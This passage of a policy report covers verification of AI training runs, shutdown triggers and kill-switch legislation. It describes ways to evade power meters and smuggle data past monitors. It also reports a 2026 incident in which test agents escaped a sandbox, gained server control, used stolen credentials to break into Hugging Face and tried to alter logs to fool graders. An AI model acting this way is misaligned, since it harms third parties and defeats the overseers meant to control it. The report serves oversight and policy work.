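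The layers fail in different ways, so one can detect cheating that another misses. A chip with a hidden flaw might sign false certificates, but an outside sensor could still measure the power it draws. A state that wanted to plant such a flaw would need engineers to design it and factory staff to approve the change, and any of them could reveal the plan. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic. Taps and sensors would both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so compromising those computers could defeat both. A closed military project would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

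Even the complete set is meant for operations that use thousands of chips for months. Sensors and interviews would probably miss a dangerous model running on a few servers. Taps or on-chip features might detect it, but only on chips that had them.

### A data centre that both sides trust

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately starts from pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. It concludes that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would be extremely hard to verify, but that rules for data centres would not be.

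In one proposed scheme, each data centre would contain dedicated verification hardware that records evidence of what happened there. One further data centre, verified by both sides, would run confidential computations to examine that evidence without exposing the secrets it contains. Because the verification hardware is simple and does only one thing, two governments that distrust each other could inspect it much more easily than an AI chip.

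*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for such a device. The device would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and hash all traffic in both directions. The overseer would receive only the hashes. It could later pick some of them and require the developer to bring the original data to a confidential facility, which would rerun the computation and check whether the declared model produces that output. By the sampling formula, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting if 0.1% of records were misreported.

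The design doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, so each side gets a copy of the signal and can check the other's equipment but not interfere with it. When the device uses random numbers, each side commits to one before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The device also overwrites spare fields in the messages and evens out their timing, since a developer could use either to smuggle data out.

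The biggest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Because of rounding differences in the hardware, a rerun may not reproduce an answer exactly, so the overseer has to tolerate small deviations. Someone cheating could use these deviations to hide about 0.1 bits in every token (a word or piece of a word). At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would solve this. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software for this in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

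A more basic limit is that the design does not stop secret work, but only makes it hard to get the results out of the building. That is enough if the concern is that someone will smuggle out a model, but much less adequate if the danger comes from what an AI system does inside the data centre.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules for data-centre computations in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". They rate the ability to detect a computing emergency in time to respond as "no" in 2025 and "maybe" after the same five years. They write that some agreements would need major investment in verification equipment. Baker and colleagues would develop and pilot the technology first, then have the world's best attackers try to break it, and only then manufacture it in quantity. The spending they cite is small. Grants for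 one family of verification devices came to $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. A demonstration of Cankaya's device should cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

If efficiency triples every year, the illustrative rate in the previous section, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. By Shavit's figures, a run close to that size would require around 20,000 inspections a year at a developer with 100,000 chips, instead of about sixty. Harack's pessimistic assumptions allow for this, but the verification hardware would then have to reach small data centres as well as large ones.

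### Inspectors in place of missing technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI concede that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. On this view, the main obstacle is political will.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes one of Scher and Thiergart's methods. Inspectors take temporary control of the developer's machines, run each permitted task, and record its physical signature, such as the pattern of power use. They then monitor the chips and investigate anything that does not match. This method does not require examples of forbidden work or guesses about how a developer might disguise it. Scher and Thiergart also consider networking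 equipment that limits how fast chips can exchange data. Training needs far more of this traffic than inference, so a data centre with slow enough connections could serve customers but would be poorly suited to training a large model.

These inspections would be intrusive. Inspectors would handle the machines, see how the developer builds and runs its clusters, and might have to stay on site to make sure that nobody altered the sensors. In nuclear inspections, the host country's staff accompany the inspectors everywhere, which limits spying but also gives the host a chance to steer them. Human auditors who design new tests as they go would learn something from each result, and Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteers to keep them from leaking secrets. AI auditors might be easier, since an operator can wipe their memory, but both sides would have to trust them to do the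 job.

Inspections also have limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Without logs, an inspector learns only what the chips are doing that day, and a developer can pause a training run for the visit. The most demanding form of auditing, which adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring, is not feasible yet. Inspections can therefore replace some of the missing technology, but a strict inspection regime needs several of the same technologies to be developed first.

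### What tests on real chips have found

Researchers had already identified jobs on supercomputers from their power use, but they assumed the operator was not trying to hide anything. Several studies in 2026 tested what happens when the operator disguises its training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training is distinguishable mainly because the chip updates the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

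They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The software was tested on each disguise after learning from examples of the other three, and for three of the four it caught at least 99% of the recordings. The hardest disguise to detect updated only a small set of added weights and mixed those updates with ordinary inference. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but an extra rule that looks for the brief power dip of a weight update raised it to at least 98%. Every disguise also slowed training by 28 to 69%, which gives an overseer more time.

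Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own power and temperature readings instead of an outside probe. Their detector was 98% accurate overall but only 43% accurate against a similar disguise designed with knowledge of how the detector worked. The method needs no extra hardware, but the readings pass through software that the developer controls, so a dishonest developer could replay old readings.

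Kimpson tested Scher and Thiergart's signature idea in November, also on one H200. Kimpson built the detector using only recordings of permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and idling). It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training run between customer requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

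One false alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if every chip in a cluster of 100,000 behaved like this one, inspectors would get over 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised one together, as should happen in a large training run. Nobody has tested whether this works. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's detector reacted to harmless scientific computing just as it did to training.

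Kimpson's most useful result is that a developer could hide training from the detector by slipping some into the recordings of permitted work, since the developer runs the chip while the inspectors make them. Part of these recordings sets the threshold for an alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of that part raised the threshold so far that the detector missed the best-hidden run completely. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the inspectors would have seen nothing wrong. If they had tested it by running undisguised training themselves, it would have passed, because it still caught such training almost every time. The test has to resemble the best-hidden work that they hope to catch.

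How much could a developer hide from a power meter? Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, answer with a formula. Let *h* be the share of a machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The most hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of the same capacity, is the smaller of two limits:

*β*(*h*) = min[ *s* × *h* + *b*, *γ* × (1 − *h*) ]

The left-hand limit comes from energy. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format and on the numbers themselves, so a developer can do its declared work with less energy and use the difference for something else. *s* measures that uncertainty, and *b* covers the power the machine uses for anything other than computing. The right-hand limit is the time left over, multiplied by *γ*, the speedup possible if the hidden work uses a simpler number format. Measurements on an Nvidia A100 give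 *s* ≈ 2.14, *b* ≈ 0.26 and *γ* = 2. The limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where *β* is 1.16, so a power meter alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to the machine's entire declared capacity.

That is a worst case, and the cheating schedule Kimpson and colleagues constructed hid at least 0.41. An overseer that reruns the declared work under the same conditions learns how much energy the work should take, which reduces *s*. To reduce *b* as well, the overseer would have to observe or restrict how the machine idles. With the tightest restrictions they consider, the limit falls to 0.059. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 5.9% of capacity would still allow 10²⁶ hidden operations in about six and a half months.

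Both experiments with electrical current probes used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. Kimpson also did not test disguises tuned to beat the detector, which a government's engineers would develop. The larger claims are still supported only by designs. Cankaya's gateway has existed only as a software simulation running at 39 million bits a second, while a single data-centre link carries 100 billion. There is still no test of Shavit's transcripts that a determined forger could not beat, and the confidential data centre central to the Oxford scheme is still a proposal. An overseer that had to start work in December 2026 could send inspectors, interview staff and clamp probes to cables, but it would have to trust much of what the developer declared.

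## Judging that a project is dangerous enough to stop

Once an overseer has verified a training run, it knows roughly how much compute the developer used and perhaps what data went in, but not whether the model is dangerous. Most large runs produce nothing anyone would want to stop, and a model of ordinary size can do serious harm. To justify a shutdown order, the overseer needs evidence about how the model behaves and how well the developer controls it. An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how hard that evidence can be to interpret, even for the company that holds all of it.

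### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out a task step by step with little human direction. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack, so OpenAI had left out the safeguards that stop its commercial models from attacking computers. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began looking for answers elsewhere.

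According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started in May, when agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. The server crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control over it. They rebuilt the server, closed the routes they knew of, and let the tests resume on 7 July.

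A day later, agents had found another way onto the internet. They collected Hugging Face users' exposed login credentials. Between 11 and 13 July they used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy private data. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of them gained nothing by it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they already had an answer that the company's grading software would have accepted, but had read online that the test also checked the method.

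Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal network prompted its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found that the agents held credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after one of its teams had first seen agents online.

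California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape. He also writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, whereas according to OpenAI's report, it learned from the alert of 19 July. The difference hardly matters to an overseer, because in both accounts OpenAI found out after the break-in was over. More troublingly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests. OpenAI had allegedly made only 27 of these cases public.

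An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegations are still before the court, but OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

### What an overseer could have known in time

An outside overseer would probably have noticed nothing, because a well-known company was running a routine test in its own research environment. The model behind most of the attack was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part. OpenAI had trained the first model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents, qualities that a FLOP count doesn't measure.

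Someone inside OpenAI had detected the problem about six weeks before the break-in, but the company failed to judge correctly how serious it was. An overseer would therefore have needed access to the company's internal evidence and enough understanding to interpret it better than the company did.

Incident reports require the least access, since the developer writes them. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed cutting this to 48 hours for most incidents, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The 24-hour limit for reporting an imminent catastrophic risk would not change. If the discovery of 5 July had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and a 48-hour deadline on 7 July, four days before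 it began.

But the people leading OpenAI's response did not yet understand that the agents were working together. An honest report on 7 July would have described a compromised server that staff had already repaired, and the overseer would have had little reason to object.

Incident reports can also make the most candid developer look the most dangerous. When the breach became public, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the other companies' silence does not mean nothing had happened there. Meta disclosed a case of its own soon afterwards.

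The developer's own monitoring records would reach an overseer faster, provided the overseer had a live feed of alerts or could search the logs. OpenAI has software that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and flags signs of misbehaviour, but the software did not run on the tests in question. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI was assessing its own product after weeks of studying the incident.

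Such records cover only what the developer chose to monitor, and METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. An AI system may also interfere with the records. Some agents in the July tests tried to erase or alter their logs to deceive the grading software, though OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed what its monitors ultimately saw. If an alert can lead to a shutdown, the developer also has an incentive to have fewer alerts, so an overseer would have to require monitoring of every run and treat gaps as violations.

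Embedded auditors might have done better. These are outsiders who work inside the company for months, with access to its logs, staff and meetings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at power plants. An auditor who knew what one OpenAI team had seen in late May could have connected it with the alert of 27 June and the compromised server of 5 July, which OpenAI's own incident leaders did not do.

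The value of such auditors depends on what the company lets them examine. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the incident. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. It also says the two groups agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They could explain how the models had behaved, but an overseer would also need to know whether the company could be trusted to stop the models next time. Auditors who rely on the company for access or fees may hesitate to displease it, and those who stay for years may come to share its views.

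OpenAI has since backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing, as Mills (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*. But OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking, so auditors who look only at upcoming products could miss a similar model.

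### Testing the model and testing the argument

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer or planning how to produce a pathogen. Testers need the model itself, preferably with its safety filters off, plenty of compute, and help from the developer's engineers. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because better instructions or more time might have led to success. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

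The result also depends on how the testers set up the model. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT. An overseer that tested only the commercial version would have seen a model much less prone to such attacks than the one OpenAI's researchers were using.

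ExploitGym was itself a capability evaluation, run with the safeguards off for good reason. An overseer that orders more such tests on more capable models adds to the danger unless it also checks where they are run.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer has to write it, and the overseer looks for flaws in it. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long required safety cases. The overseer needs the underlying data as well as the text, and staff who understand both.

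A safety case for the July tests would presumably have stated that agents could not reach the internet. OpenAI could truthfully have cited its testing and validation of the sandbox as evidence. The conclusion would still have been wrong, because the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Writers of safety cases are also tempted to start from the conclusion. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe.

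Even so, a safety case could have been the most useful document in this incident, because it would have set out in advance what had to remain true. When agents reached the internet on 26 May, a central claim became false, and the team that noticed would have known it. Under a rule that work stops when a central claim fails, the overseer would not have had to predict anything about Hugging Face or anyone else, and would have had to prove only that the claim was false, which is far easier than proving that the model was dangerous.

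California already receives slightly similar reports. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The episode took less than three months, from the first note in May to the public announcement.

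### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers carry out 1,000 large training runs a year and that one of them is truly dangerous. A test catches 95% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. It will probably flag the dangerous run, but it will also flag about 20 of the 999 safe runs (999 × 0.02 = 19.98). The chance that a flagged run is dangerous is therefore:

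0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 19.98) ≈ 4.5%

If an overseer ordered a shutdown after every alarm, about 95% of its orders would be wrong. It could instead order a second test of every flagged run and shut down only the runs that fail both tests. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it clears 98% of the 20 safe runs that were flagged. The table gives the averages over ten years, in which ten runs would be dangerous.

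| Basis for an order | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Share of orders that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Two alarms from independent tests | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Two alarms, but the second test repeats half of the first's false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The last row shows how much depends on independence. Two hacking tests that the same team runs on the same equipment will tend to go wrong on the same models. Pairing a hacking test with an auditor's reading of the internal logs would be better, since a fault in one is less likely to affect the other.

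The second test takes time, and a dangerous model could do harm before it is finished. In a graduated response, the overseer would therefore take a mild, temporary measure at the first alarm. It could forbid the developer to copy the weights elsewhere and pause the run for three days while another team tests the model. With about 21 alarms a year, the pauses would add up to about 63 days a year across all developers. Only the runs that failed both tests, roughly 13 in a decade, would face a lasting order, and nine of those orders would be right. However, the overseer would release one dangerous run in ten, compared with one in twenty if it issued lasting orders after the first alarm alone.

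The example also assumes that the rate of dangerous runs is known. If ten of the 1,000 runs were dangerous instead of one, the first alarm would be right about a third of the time (9.5 ÷ 29.3 ≈ 32%). Nobody has measured the rate, so two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement

One way to avoid that disagreement is to decide in advance what will trigger an intervention. Developers can then plan for the rule, and officials can't easily misuse it to punish an enemy. A compute trigger is the clearest kind because it is a single number. But a developer can stop just below that number, and officials can't tell from it how the model will behave. When Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

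Capability triggers are tied more directly to the danger. An overseer might intervene, for example, when a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without help. Test results would usually come late, and they would depend on the testers' skill. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. The trigger could then apply to nearly every project, so it would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones, and enforcing it would amount to a general pause.

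Incident triggers depend on what has already happened, which makes them harder to dispute, but whoever drafts them has to anticipate the incident. California's reporting law had this problem in its first year. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. With few exceptions, the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe, and KQED notes that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI, which had once fought the law, later asked California to toughen it, according to The Next Web.

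A trigger also works only if whoever controls it sticks to it. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models crossed certain red lines.

An overseer with discretion could have acted on the Hugging Face case even if no law had foreseen it. But OpenAI's on-call staff also had discretion on 27 June, and they found an explanation for the alert and let the test run. An overseer's officials could make the same mistake, particularly if a powerful company told them everything was under control.

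A fixed trigger works best for the temporary pause, where speed matters and a mistake does little harm, while judgement works best for the lasting order. Since the incident, OpenAI has adopted a fixed trigger for the most severe alerts. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe enough, because the staff had confirmed that the activity was real. An overseer could apply the same rule to alerts from any developer.

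### Acting on weak evidence

Some people would accept many more mistakes than this, because an overseer can lift a shutdown order but may be unable to undo the harm that it failed to prevent. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a safe run, *H* the cost of letting a dangerous one continue, and *p* the probability that the run is dangerous. Stopping it has the lower expected cost when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

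If the harm would be 100 times as bad as a mistaken order, the overseer should act whenever *p*, the probability of danger, exceeds about 1%. In the invented example, a single alarm means a 4.5% chance of danger, so the overseer should stop the run even though the alarm is probably false. The overseer should not wait for proof, which might come too late if the model can copy itself to outside servers.

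Critics of this reasoning can object that a large enough *H* would justify almost any order. If the harm is 10,000 times as great, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Any run in the example has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it, so the overseer could stop every project without waiting for an alarm. At 100,000 times, the overseer could also stop runs that had passed the test, since about one in 20,000 of those is dangerous. If *H* is human extinction, almost no developer could show that its project was safe enough to continue. The official who chooses the value of *H* therefore in effect decides the case, and could use the formula to justify arbitrary orders, even in bad faith. This is more worrying when the evidence is disputed, as it was against Claude Fable 5, one of the models that the US order of June 2026 took offline.

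Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. The formula suggests a partial answer, because *C* depends on what the overseer orders. A three-day pause costs far less than closing a company's data centre for a year, so much weaker evidence can justify it. But the costs add up if the overseer keeps renewing the pause. Each renewal should therefore require stronger evidence than the last, and the pause should end automatically if the overseer has found nothing new.

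## Legal powers to order a shutdown

As of December 2026, American law gives officials very little power to order an AI project to stop. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties from developers that violate it, but it does not let any official order a developer to switch off a model.

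Governments can sometimes force a shutdown using laws written for other purposes. The June 2026 order against two Claude models relied on export controls, and Bonta's lawsuit seeks an injunction forcing OpenAI to change its practices. An injunction can be as strong as any shutdown order, but the state must first persuade a judge that the company broke an existing law, and an AI project can be dangerous without breaking one.

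### The AI Kill Switch Act

If passed, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to have an off switch and would let the federal government order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

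Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules on the shutdown switch. Companies would need the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down entirely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as hospitals or power companies that may depend on the model.

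The Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before making that determination, but neither could veto the order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. Keeping the weights would make a mistaken order reversible and save the evidence, but it would also leave a copy that someone could steal.

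A company that objects would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not suspend the order during the court's review, so the company would have to ask the court for a stay.

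The bill's approach makes sense as a way to prevent delay, but a wrong order could last for months. The bill sets no expiry date and does not require the Secretary to renew the order based on new evidence. Either safeguard would limit the damage without slowing the first response.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Fines for other violations could reach $2 million a day. A company that barely meets the bill's revenue test, described below, earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company earning fifty times as much would take in about $68 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to shut down its main product. The Secretary could then refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

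Under one exception, a technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This looks like a mistake because, read literally, it would excuse an off switch that failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it in that time.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

An AI system counts as covered technology if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million pays for 50 million hours, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ useful operations at 40% of full speed, which is close to the common threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the price halved, the same money would buy twice as much computing, and larger models would fall outside the law. Better algorithms would have a similar effect. But the Secretary would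 have to update the definition every year and could correct for both.

A company is covered only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts small businesses, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product would be exempt, as would a company that used its only model solely for its own research. A developer that only published its model's weights for download would probably be exempt too.

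The bill is less clear about an unreleased model at a company that sells other models. It refers to "such technology" throughout. If that means large AI systems in general, OpenAI's sales of commercial models would bring its research models within the law. A well-advised company would argue that it means the particular system, which would exempt a research model that nobody outside the company can use, and a new commercial model until the year after it had earned $500 million.

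Another weak point is that the listed actions do not include halting a training run. They are all ways to stop people from using a model or to stop the model from running. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might still order a halt to training as a "proportionate" action, but a court could conclude that Congress meant to regulate only finished models.

### Whether it would have applied to the incidents its sponsors cite

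*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the June order against the Claude models, but the bill fits both events badly. Its text has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so its drafters probably did not have that incident in mind.

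By the sponsors' account, the government acted against the Claude models because they were so good at hacking. Having a dangerous ability is not a covered incident. The four kinds of incident are:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
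- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill lets the Secretary issue orders only after one of these incidents has occurred, so the Secretary could not have used it against either Claude model without one. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter quoted in the announcement, praises the bill for letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage on what controls companies might have to build.

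In the Hugging Face case, the main obstacle is that all four kinds exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was exempt. The government could answer that the test covered only the sandbox, not Hugging Face's servers. The government's reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better, but a Secretary who had to act within hours would be relying on an untested legal argument.

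The first escape, in May, is an easier case because those agents were in training rather than taking a test. If the escape counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of learning of it, or by about 10 June. That was a month before the break-in, so the Secretary could have ordered action in time, provided the bill covers unreleased models.

The bill's exclusion for testing is sensible in purpose, since companies would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. But testing is also when a company is most likely to catch a model hiding its abilities, and the bill would not count that discovery. A narrower exclusion, limited to events whose effects stay inside the test environment, would protect honest testing without exempting a model's escape from that environment.

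Outside of testing, the definition is, if anything, too broad. It sets no minimum level of harm, so an office assistant that pursued a trivial goal of its own could count as a loss of control. Only the proportionality requirement would stop the Secretary from overreacting. The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down, but that result doesn't settle who should be able to order a shutdown.

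### California's second attempt

Two years earlier, in 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able, before training began, to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown included stopping the training itself, which the federal bill leaves out. The developer would have controlled the shutdown, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. This is the bill Newsom vetoed over its focus on the largest models.

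In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A panel of four outside experts advised on the resulting framework, and the state published it on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

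The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) notes that lawmakers could propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority".

The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This modest power would work well against a defiant company, but it would have done little in July, when OpenAI failed to understand what was happening rather than refusing to act. The recommendations address this problem with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, which should also open unreleased models to outside scrutiny. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, so a faulty shutdown mechanism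 would be more likely to be found before an emergency.

The panel also wants the state to license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. An emergency order would probably depend on an auditor's evidence, so this pressure could delay or prevent it.

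Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This work can happen entirely inside a company, so a law covering only products would not apply to it. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give officials something to measure.

A separate proposal, a California ballot initiative, would create a commission to certify AI companies every year. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's summary, the commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. In limited circumstances, it could also delay an expansion of an AI system's capabilities, which would let it act before anything had gone wrong.

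### Other proposals in Washington

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, reached the House on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, wants duties that increase with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

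The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's emergency authority applies only where there is "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This definition can be met before any harm occurs, and it covers risks from developing, storing or using a model as well as from releasing it. In both respects it is broader than the AI Kill Switch Act.

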